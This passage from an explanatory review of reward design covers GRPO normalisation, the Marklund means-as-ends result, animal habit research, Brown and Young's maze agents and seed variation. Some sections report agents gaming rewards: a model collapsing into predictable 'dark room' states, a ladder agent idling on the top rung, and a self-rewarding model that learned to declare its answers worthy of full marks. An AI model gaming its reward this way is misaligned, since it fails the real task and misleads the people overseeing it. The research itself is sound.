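Dividing by the group's standard deviation may add to the problem. If all four answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, the short answer's reward equals the weight on brevity and the others get 0. The advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 whether that weight is 1 or 0.01. The division can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues saw the same insensitivity with GDPO, their variant of GRPO, which normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards.

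Changing the condition for the length reward had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues gave this reward only for correct answers, the share of AIME answers over the length limit under GRPO rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. With GDPO, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The effect of the weights also became more predictable. On MATH, another set of competition problems, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of answers over the limit. Here the designers got better control by choosing which combination of results to reward than by adjusting the size of the rewards.

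### A small bonus that took over

Stretching small differences can ruin a run. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based environment called ALFWorld. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure. Wang added bonuses for improving at predicting the next observation, totaling at most 0.1 per episode. Like those of Ng and colleagues, these bonuses were differences in a potential, but the potential scored the model's own predictions instead of the situation, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

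Runs that kept the bonus throughout and used GRPO's usual division collapsed in ALFWorld. The models ended up predicting their observations perfectly but completing essentially no tasks. Early on, all the attempts in a group often failed, so the bonus was one of the few differences between them, and the division scaled it up to full size. The models moved towards predictable situations and succeeded less often, so even more groups failed entirely. Reducing the bonus to a tenth of its size did not prevent the collapse.

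When Wang removed the division but kept the bonus, the model completed 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without a bonus. Removing both gave 52.6%, so the bonus didn't help even without the division.

The timing of the bonus did matter. In one run, Wang slowly reduced the bonus to zero, but the decline began while it was still about two thirds of its original size. The model did not recover during around 30 further steps with almost no bonus. In another run, Wang removed the bonus before the decline began, and the model finished at 40.1%. Wang ran many of these variants with only one random seed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between runs that collapsed and runs that didn't.

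Dropping the division is not a general remedy. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the division makes learning faster than plain REINFORCE because it takes larger steps on questions where larger steps are safe. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools without the division, the model never learned the required output format in any of five runs, while ordinary GRPO reached 76% correct formatting.

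### Paying for means as if they were ends

A designer who rewards progress may be rewarding something that is useful only because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and a successful attempt takes the agent to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of $-1$ per step. There the agent can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ once and sends the agent back to the common state.

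Let $M$ be 100 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and receives a total reward of $100 - 1 = 99$, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer regards the intermediate state as progress and changes the reward for each step there from $-1$ to $1$. An agent that keeps completing rounds now receives 101 per round, slightly less than 1 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state receives 1 per step, so staying is the best policy. Under the original reward, that agent would receive $-1$ per step, the lowest average any policy could produce.

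The general result uses the value of a state, $V_*(s)$, which measures how much reward the agent can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average, if it acts as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues say that a substitute reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*.$$

They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the best policy under $\hat r$ stays in the intermediate state forever if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With the numbers above, mixing 3% value into 97% reward is enough.

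This sensitivity comes from two features of the environment. The agent cannot visit the highly rewarding state often, and it can often visit another state with high value but a reward well below average. A small reward received at every step then outweighs a large one received rarely. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their three-state example, but they expect more complex environments with these two features to behave similarly.

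A common method of learning rewards from people can produce this mistake even if designers don't make it themselves. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward that would explain their choices, on the assumption that they judge only what happens within the clips. If people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, the fitted reward includes the value of that final state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with single-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant.

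In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, after which no more reward is available. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while it climbed, which suggests that people's expectation of what would come next had become part of the reward.

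The same information would have been harmless as potentials. If $\Phi(s) = V_*(s)$, the agent gains when it reaches a promising state and gains nothing by waiting there. The course notes in *Reward Shaping* point out that every state then has a value of zero in the modified task. Small errors can still cause trouble in related schemes, such as one that rewards agents with the advantage of each action. An exact advantage preserves the best policies, but Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues in which agents trained on learned approximations did poorly.

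Unlike the CoinRun agent, the agent in the three-state example does what its reward favours, so more varied training levels would not change the result and any fix has to change the reward.

### How long a rewarded habit lasts

The idea of shaping comes from animal training. *Reward Shaping* traces it to B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler steps. Psychologists later studied how the timing of rewards affects behaviour, and one of their best-known findings is that animals give up more slowly after rewards stop if they had been rewarded only some of the time.

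Mowrer and Jones (1945), in *Habit Strength as a Function of the Pattern of Reinforcement*, trained rats to press a bar for food. Some got food for every press, and others for every second, third or fourth press. When the food stopped, the rats gradually stopped pressing, a decline called extinction. Those that had been rewarded every time made about 128 further presses on average, while the other groups made about 188, 215 and 272, respectively.

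Mowrer and Jones measured how long the rats kept pressing after the food stopped. This cannot show what the rats were pressing for, or whether occasional reward made them care more about pressing. A rat used to long gaps between rewards may also take longer to notice that the food has stopped. Mowrer and Jones also divided each group's presses by the number it had needed for one piece of food, which gave about 128, 94, 72 and 68. Counted this way, the rats that had worked hardest for each reward gave up soonest.

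Extinction does not fully apply to artificial agents either. An agent whose weights no longer change will keep a habit without reward. Even during training, GRPO makes no correction when every answer in a group earns 0, because its updates depend on differences in reward between the answers. To remove a habit, the designer has to reward an alternative that the agent actually tries.

### Habits and goals

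Experimenters test what an animal is working for by changing how much the reward is worth to it and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) had rats press a lever for one kind of food, while a second kind arrived regardless of what they did. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, so that it learned to avoid that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food. The rats pressed less if they had learned to avoid the food they used to press for than if they had learned to avoid the other food.

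The rats got no food during this last stage, so they could not have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. An animal that passes this devaluation test is acting for a goal, meaning that its behaviour depends on the current value of the result, while one that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants is acting from habit.

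The amount of training can determine which of these happens. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. The kind of schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, the animal receives food after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it, so extra presses bring little more food. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported in 1983 that rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less after devaluation, while rats trained on an interval schedule pressed about as much as before.

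Of the animal experiments, these bear most directly on steering, because they show that a reward schedule can affect whether behaviour is tied to a goal at all. They don't show that a schedule can give an animal a new goal, since the rats wanted food from the start and the schedule affected only how closely their pressing depended on wanting it.

In people, the effect of long training is less certain. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning*, had volunteers press buttons for snacks on an interval schedule. The experimenters then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days did not. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried in five experiments to produce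 habits through longer training and failed each time.

The test would also distinguish between the two lever-pulling networks described earlier, one with a memory and one without. If an experimenter could signal to both networks that the left lever had become worthless, without letting them pull it, only a network that could use this information would change its choice.

### When instinct wins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals commercially for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they reported training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species and described several cases in which rewarded behaviour broke down.

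A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. It managed one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. With two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box, as a raccoon does when it washes food, even though this delayed the reward. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank. They did so eagerly at first, but over weeks they began dropping the coins, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually needed about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet.

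Making the pig hungrier, which should have made the food worth more, only strengthened the behaviour, until the pig no longer earned enough to eat in a day. The same problem appeared in one pig after another. The Brelands called it instinctive drift, because the animals slipped towards what their species does naturally with food.

These are observations by trainers who mostly succeeded in training their animals, made without control groups or a devaluation test. They can't show whether the pig had come to want to root at the coins or was reacting in a fixed way to something it associated with food. Either way, an existing disposition overrode behaviour that the schedule had already established, and the drift reduced the animal's reward.

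### Paying people for what they enjoy

Experiments on rewarding people come closer to testing final values, because they measure what people choose to do after the reward ends. *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, 1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out during free play and offered no reward. Children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those given a surprise certificate and 16.7% for those given nothing.

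Two of the groups had received the same reward for the same activity. If a reward simply strengthened whatever came before it, both groups should have shown the same result. Lepper and colleagues' explanation was that children who had drawn to get a certificate came to see drawing as something one does for a certificate.

Psychologists then argued for decades about how general this effect is. *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1994) combined 96 experiments and found no overall harm from rewards, except when people were promised a tangible reward and received it merely for doing a task. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments and found harm more widely. Compared with no reward, a reward for taking part lowered people's later free choice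 of the activity by 0.40 standard deviations. Rewards for finishing the task lowered it by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28, while praise raised it by 0.33.

The disagreement came partly from which experiments each side combined. Deci and colleagues left out dull tasks, reasoning that a reward can't undermine an interest that was never there. Cameron, Banko and Pierce's 2001 review of 145 experiments included both dull and enjoyable tasks. The review also found that promised, tangible rewards reduced later interest in tasks people already enjoyed when the rewards were only loosely tied to performance. Rewards increased later interest in dull tasks. Both sides therefore accept that rewards can reduce people's interest in something they enjoyed, and a schedule that creates an interest in one person may weaken it in someone who already had it.

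## The order in which goals are rewarded

A reward's effect on a person's interest in an activity depends partly on how interested the person already was. Something similar may hold for artificial agents, because an agent that has learned to pursue one goal carries it into the next stage of training. The maze experiments of Brown and Young are the most direct test so far of how a sequence of rewarded goals shapes an agent's final values.

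### One goal, then another

Each agent began with random weights and trained in mazes that contained one goal object of a fixed colour and shape. There were three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which gave 12 agents after the first stage. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for a second stage on a different red or black object, which gave another 96 agents. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the image, so results for the two colours should mirror each other. Each stage lasted three million steps and used the same rewards. Every agent was a convolutional network, a standard type for images, with 4.8 million weights, and was trained with PPO, the method used to train the CoinRun agents.

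Brown and Young trained another 190 agents to study the effect of distractors, which are extra objects in the maze that give no reward. This brought the total to 298 agents.

Brown and Young fitted the preference scores described earlier using the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. They treated reaching neither object as a third competitor and set its score to zero, so a positive score means that the agent tends to go for an object. Most objects had negative scores, meaning that the agent tended to leave them alone.

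Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's choice in 89.7% of the pairs held out from fitting, compared with about half for guessing. So a single ranking of 24 objects accounts for most of an agent's choices. Agents that got lost when they saw two objects, or went to the nearer one, would not have produced such a ranking. The result doesn't show that a designer would want this ranking, or that the network contains anything like a list of scores.

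### What the first stage leaves behind

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as redness, by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Among agents trained in one stage, shape generally outweighed colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and the weakest was black, which is also the colour of the maze walls.

Whether an agent favored shape or color depended on the goal it had trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

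Values from the first stage of training usually persisted after the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise matching agents never trained on them. Agents trained on a larger number of different features also pursued a wider range of objects.

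This persistence makes sense because the agent never lost time in the second stage by going to a blue object or a diamond. Without distractors, the mazes contained neither. Training rewarded the agent for pursuing red crosses but did not discourage it from pursuing anything else.

When the two goals shared a feature, agents on average came to value that feature more during the second stage, while the new feature gained much less value than it would have if the goals had had nothing in common. For example, Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

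The training curves suggest why. When an agent's goal changed, its reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. Some agents' reward did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that they already pursued. An agent that heads for anything red will reach a red cross without having learned anything about crosses. It then receives about as much reward as its baseline predicts, so the advantages are close to zero and the agent learns little more.

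Psychologists call the same effect in animals blocking. If an animal has learned that a light signals food, and a tone is then added to the light, the animal learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a model in which learning depends on the difference between the expected and actual outcomes. Neural networks can show a related effect called gradient starvation, in which features that are easy to learn dominate the updates and the network learns little about the others.

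Blocking makes the order of training matter. When the goals shared a feature, the agents often valued crosses much less if they belonged to the second goal rather than the first. When the goals had no feature in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

### Predicting values from the training history

Brown and Young built a small model, latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, the latent variables $w$, and simulates how training would change them.

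A list $\phi_g$ describes each object $g$, with a 1 for every feature the object has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v_g = \phi_g \cdot S w.$$

The table of numbers $S$ is the same for all agents. It records how easily the network picks up each feature, and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If $g$ is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

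$$p_g = \frac{e^{v_g}}{1 + e^{v_g}}.$$

With a second object $h$ in the maze, the denominator becomes $1 + e^{v_g} + e^{v_h}$, where the 1 represents the possibility that the agent reaches neither object.

During each simulated stage, $w$ changes so as to increase

$$J = p_g + \tau\,\big[-p_g \log p_g - (1 - p_g)\log(1 - p_g)\big].$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The term in brackets is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or not, and $\tau$ is a positive number that sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep growing for as long as training lasted. With it, the gradient is

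$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v_g)\, p_g (1 - p_g)\, S^{\top}\phi_g,$$

which reaches zero when $v_g = 1/\tau$. Every change to $w$ during the stage points along the same line, $S^{\top}\phi_g$, so it is easy to work out where $w$ will end up:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi_g.$$

Each stage moves $w$ to the nearest point where the current goal has the target value $1/\tau$. Training adds only the value the goal still lacks and divides it among the goal's features.

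A small example has three features: red, cross and diamond. All are equally easy to learn and have no effect on each other, the starting weights are zero and the target value is 2. Training on a red cross raises red and cross by 1 each. A red diamond is then already worth 1 because it is red, so a second stage on red diamonds adds only 1 more, split equally between red and diamond.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
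|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

These few numbers reproduce the main findings. The cross keeps its value through the second stage, the value of the shared colour increases, and the diamond gains half the value it would have gained on its own. Reversing the stages swaps the values of the cross and the diamond.

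In this example, after training on the red cross and then the red diamond, the agent values a red cross at $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$ and a red diamond at $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$. If it met both and reached one, it would choose the cross with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, even though its most recent rewards all came from diamonds.

If the goals share no feature, the order in which they are rewarded has no effect. Training on a blue cross and then a red diamond adds 1 to each of the four features, and so does training in the reverse order.

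The rule also implies that a designer can remove the effect of order by alternating between the goals. Repeating the two stages in the example brings the values closer to $4/3$ for red and $2/3$ for each shape, whichever goal comes first. With $n$ shapes instead of two, all of them red, the values approach $2n/(n+1)$ for red and $2/(n+1)$ for each shape. Using more shapes therefore moves the agent's values towards the colour. Brown and Young did not train any agent for more than two stages, so these are consequences of the model and not experimental results.

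### What the fitted model adds

The full model has 57 adjustable settings: the 55 entries of $S$ that can be nonzero, $\tau$, and a common starting value for the latent variables. Brown and Young fitted them to the agents' choices. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so the target value is about 1.43, at which an agent would reach a lone goal 81% of the time. The starting value was −0.372, which is consistent with an untrained agent pursuing no particular goal.

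The fitted $S$ determines how a goal's value splits between its colour and its shape. For an agent that starts from zero, the shares are as follows.

| Training goal | Share for the colour | Share for the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |

This matches the contrast between the agent that preferred crosses and the one that preferred red things.

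Training on one feature can also change the value of others. In the fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which never served as goals, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings. A designer who looked only at the rewarded objects would miss these side effects.

With a distractor $d$ in the maze, the change to $w$ is proportional to

$$(1 - p_g)\, S^{\top}\phi_g - p_d\, S^{\top}\phi_d,$$

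where $p_d$ is the probability that the agent goes to the distractor. The features of the distractor lose value, and they lose it faster the more often the agent makes that mistake. A designer could use this to weaken an old goal, by leaving the object in the second-stage mazes without a reward. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor a red diamond, the two effects on red largely cancel, and most of the new value goes to the cross. The same remedy worked in the coin game.

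### How much the order matters

The full model correctly identified the agent's preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The fall probably comes from pairs that the agent mostly ignored, where only a few episodes decide which object counts as preferred.

Both figures come from agents that Brown and Young had also used to fit the model, so they overstate how well it predicts. A better test is to hold some agents back. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

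$$D = \sum_k \hat{p}_k \log \frac{\hat{p}_k}{q_k},$$

where $\hat{p}_k$ is the observed share of outcome $k$ and $q_k$ the predicted share. It is zero for a perfect prediction. On all 298 agents the model's average loss was 0.1513. When Brown and Young fitted it to three quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest, the loss was 0.1532, almost as low.

They also fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the results for agents with two. The table compares this harder test with the fit to all the agents, for the full model and several simpler versions.

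| Version | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| No effects between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Gives all outcomes equal probability | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The version that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model, so an agent's earlier training clearly matters. The version that ignores the order does almost as well as the full model. Its loss on held-out training histories was 0.1554, which differed from the full model's loss by less than the standard error of either figure. Leaving out the effects between features reduces accuracy about twelve times as much as leaving out the order.

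Part of the reason is that order can matter only for some agents. Of the 96 agents with two stages and no distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 trained on the same object twice. Brown and Young found the strong effects in the other 40, whose goals shared exactly one feature, so averaging over all agents makes those effects look weaker.

The two-stage test is more favourable to the full model, with a loss of 0.1851 against 0.2018. The fitting data included no two-stage agents, so the fit could not adjust $S$ to make up for a wrong account of how stages combine. Brown and Young think the effects of order are real but explain a fairly small part of the differences between agents, and that their model may not yet describe those effects fully.

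A designer of agents like these therefore benefits most from knowing every goal that earlier stages rewarded. The order of those goals becomes important when two of them overlap.

The model could also fit the agents' choices better. Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices and got a loss of 0.1247, the lowest that any model of this kind could reach. Allowing a separate value for every object lowered this to 0.0921, which suggests that the agents' values are not just sums of a value for colour and a value for shape. However, a version of the model that added terms for combinations of features but left out the spillover between features did no better than the original, with a loss of 0.1605.

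All of these results come from one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze. Shape probably matters this much only in convolutional networks, which earlier researchers had found to rely more on shape than on colour when classifying images. Brown and Young point out that much longer training might weaken the influence of easy features and old values.

Each training history produced only one agent, with one random seed. Seeds alone can change which feature an agent pursues, so if an agent that trained on crosses first differs from one that trained on diamonds first, part of the difference may be chance. Averaging over dozens of agents removes much of this noise.

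### Early experience and loss of plasticity

Brown and Young connect persistence and blocking with two known problems in training neural networks on one thing after another. The first is primacy bias. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) defined it in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a tendency to overfit early experiences that damages later learning. They had an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points.

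In another experiment, a fresh network quickly learned the task from data that a failing agent had collected. The failing agent had therefore gathered adequate experience but could no longer learn from it. Periodically resetting the last layers of such networks improved their performance.

This explanation doesn't apply well to the mazes. The robot's training method stores old experiences in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, so the earliest ones can have far more influence than later ones. PPO, by contrast, uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it.

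The other problem, loss of plasticity, does affect PPO. A network loses plasticity when long training leaves it less able to learn anything new. This differs from forgetting, in which new training damages existing abilities. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The ant walked well until the first change, then got worse with each later one. Even with constant friction, it improved for only about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

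Loss of plasticity can't easily explain the pattern of blocking, though the maze agents trained in two stages may have lost some over their six million total steps. A network that had become generally worse at learning should have struggled with any new goal. But Brown and Young's agents recovered quickly when the goal changed, and they learned a new feature much better when the two goals had nothing in common than when they shared a feature. The simpler explanation, that an agent with a useful old goal has little left to learn, predicts this difference.

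*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) describes the experiments closest to the mazes. Juliani and Ash used PPO to train agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a grid with walls. Each round of training used a new set of 100 grids. Agents that kept their networks from round to round ended up with less reward than agents that started each round with a fresh network, even though every set of grids came from the same source. The agents that did worse tended to have larger weights and more dead units, which are parts of the network that no longer respond to any input. Resetting only the final layer, as Nikishin and colleagues had done in one of their agents, didn't help. Juliani and Ash measured the agents' reward but didn't test whether old networks pursued different goals from new ones.

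Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) treats early overfitting as one symptom among several, along with growing weights, inactive units and networks that represent different situations too similarly. It covers more than 50 remedies and finds that general regularization methods often work better than those designed specifically for this problem.

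Recent work suggests that reduced exploration may explain the walking ant's collapse in reward. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the random noise that PPO adds to the ant's movements so that it tries new things. PPO normally reduces this noise during training, and reward collapsed along with the noise. A penalty on large weights was already known to prevent the failure, and it also keeps the noise higher. When Grieco and colleagues copied only the noise levels from a run with the penalty into ordinary training, the ant did about as well as with the penalty.

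They found the same with a robot arm. After it had learned to reach for targets, they locked one of its joints. An agent whose noise they reset to its original level soon learned to reach without the joint, and did much better than agents without the reset. Some agents that seem unable to learn may therefore just have stopped trying new actions. Grieco and colleagues studied only continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, whereas a maze agent chooses among four separate moves. Still, the trained agent in the coin example had the same difficulty, because it rarely tried going left.

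### Whether larger models escape their early training

Larger networks might have enough spare capacity to learn new things without disturbing old ones. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested this without reinforcement learning. They measured how much worse a network performs on a target task when it trains on something else first than when it trains on the target from the beginning. The harm was large in small image-recognition networks, but it shrank sharply as the networks grew and almost disappeared in the largest.

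The effect persisted in language models with between 100 million and one billion parameters. Harwani and Zheng gave larger models proportionally more data, so that none had much capacity to spare. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up predicting English worse than models trained on English in both halves. This may partly be because the first group saw less English overall, although Harwani and Zheng report that half the training was largely enough for learning to level off.

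Mixing some of the later data into the early stage reduced the harm. In the largest models, Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of the ordinary updates with English text, which improved the models' English and their average performance across the two kinds of data. The equivalent in the mazes would be to include some episodes with the second goal from the start. The projection rule also supports mixing, since alternating between goals removes the effect of order in the model.

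Pretraining is by far the longest early stage of a language model's training, and it seems to limit what later rewards can change. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models rewarded for answers that a program can check. When trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the models improved mainly on the problems they already handled well and made little progress on the hard ones. Their internal representations stayed close to those from pretraining.

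In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues controlled both stages. They pretrained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then rewarded them for correct answers. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits, even when the rewards came mostly from those digits. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but with more of it the networks got worse at the common ones.

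These experiments measured skill, so they don't show that a language model's values resist change in the same way. The second stage also damaged earlier learning more than it did in the mazes, where agents still valued blue diamonds after three million steps without one.

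## Random variation and the starting point

Brown and Young trained one agent per training history, so they could not measure how much an agent's values depend on chance. If a learner explores too little, its first reward, which may come by chance, can determine what it does from then on.

### Stuck on the first reward

Suppose a learner keeps a table of estimated rewards and always takes the action with the highest estimate. It can follow path A, which gives a reward of 1, or path B, which gives 10. Both estimates start at 0, which is pessimistic, and the learner breaks ties at random. After each trip, it moves the estimate for that path halfway towards the reward it received.

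If the learner happens to take A first, its estimate for A rises to 0.5 and its estimate for B stays at 0. It then takes A again, which raises the estimate for A to 0.75, and it keeps taking A. It never tries B, so it never corrects its estimate for B. With other random seeds, it takes B first and keeps taking B. The same schedule therefore produces two kinds of agent, and raising the reward for B to 1,000 would not change the ones that took A first.

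Optimistic starting estimates prevent this. If both estimates start at 20, a first trip along A lowers A's estimate to 10.5, so the learner switches to B. After five trips along B, its estimate has fallen to about 10.3, so the learner tries A once more. That trip lowers A's estimate to 5.75, and the learner always takes B from then on.

Even AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, will stay in a corner if it starts out believing that leaving would bring a terrible punishment, and so it never collects the evidence that would correct that belief.

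Chan expected ordinary techniques, including pretraining, imitation of human examples and rewards for exploring, to prevent most such failures. A pretrained language model tries many sensible answers from the start, but it tries some far more often than others, and reinforcement learning can widen that difference.

### Different mechanisms and different choices

Chan's doubts about reliable steering came from small networks that had learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third). The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had found that such a network places each number on several circles, each with its own frequency, and adds numbers by adding angles. Chan compared networks that differed only in their seed. They all used the whole dataset at every step, so the order of the examples couldn't differ. Nanda's network used five frequencies,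 three of Chan's used four, and another used three. The networks also differed in which frequencies they used.

Networks with different mechanisms can have the same values. Networks that have mastered modular addition give the same answer to every possible pair of numbers, whichever frequencies they use. Judged by their choices, which is the measure that matters here, they have the same goal. The seed matters for values only if the resulting mechanisms would lead to different choices in some situation the agent could meet.

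In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

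McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that takes this shortcut would label "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were much more consistent on most of the other kinds of sentence, so the seed mattered mainly where the training examples did not determine how to treat such sentences.

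The copies also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that copies that used grammar and copies that mostly ignored word order lay in separate basins of the training loss. Models between two basins do worse on the training task, so more training on the same examples would probably not turn one kind of copy into the other.

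BERT's training involved no rewards, and a rule for judging sentences is not a goal. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. In their colour and shape experiment, 100 agents that navigated equally well preferred different objects.

The amount of variation also depends on the type of network. In earlier work that McCoy and colleagues describe, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on examples that fitted two rules. Some types nearly always learned the same rule, while copies of other types split between the two. A designer may therefore be able to reduce the effect of chance by choosing a different type of network, without changing the reward schedule.

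### A model that set its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) reports much more dramatic variation between seeds. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, on 2,400 prompts that were mostly about the model itself, such as questions about its feelings and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the training program prompted the model to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used that number in GRPO. In half of the runs, Zhong added to this request that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

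Zhong ran 60 seeds from the same model, with the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models differed widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, and others declared their love of the universe or wrote as loyal members of a political party. One produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Another learned to announce that its answer was complete, well structured and worth full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be Llama-3, a model from Meta, and one claimed to be the "Guardian Angel of China".

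These personas were largely consistent across questions. Many of the trained models answered yes to almost anything, which makes their claims about consciousness less informative. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately.

Part of the spread comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the model gives 15 of its 16 answers to a prompt an 8 and the other a 9, that one-point difference, which may be pure noise, has as much effect as a nine-point difference would.

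The update then changes the judge as well as the answers, since the same weights produce both. Imagine that the model answers in a warm style with probability $p$ and in a dry style otherwise. If a fixed reward treats both styles equally, the average update leaves $p$ alone. Now suppose that the model rates each style by how often it uses it, giving $p$ to warm answers and $1-p$ to dry ones. The average push towards warmth becomes proportional to

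$$p(1-p)\big(p - (1-p)\big) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

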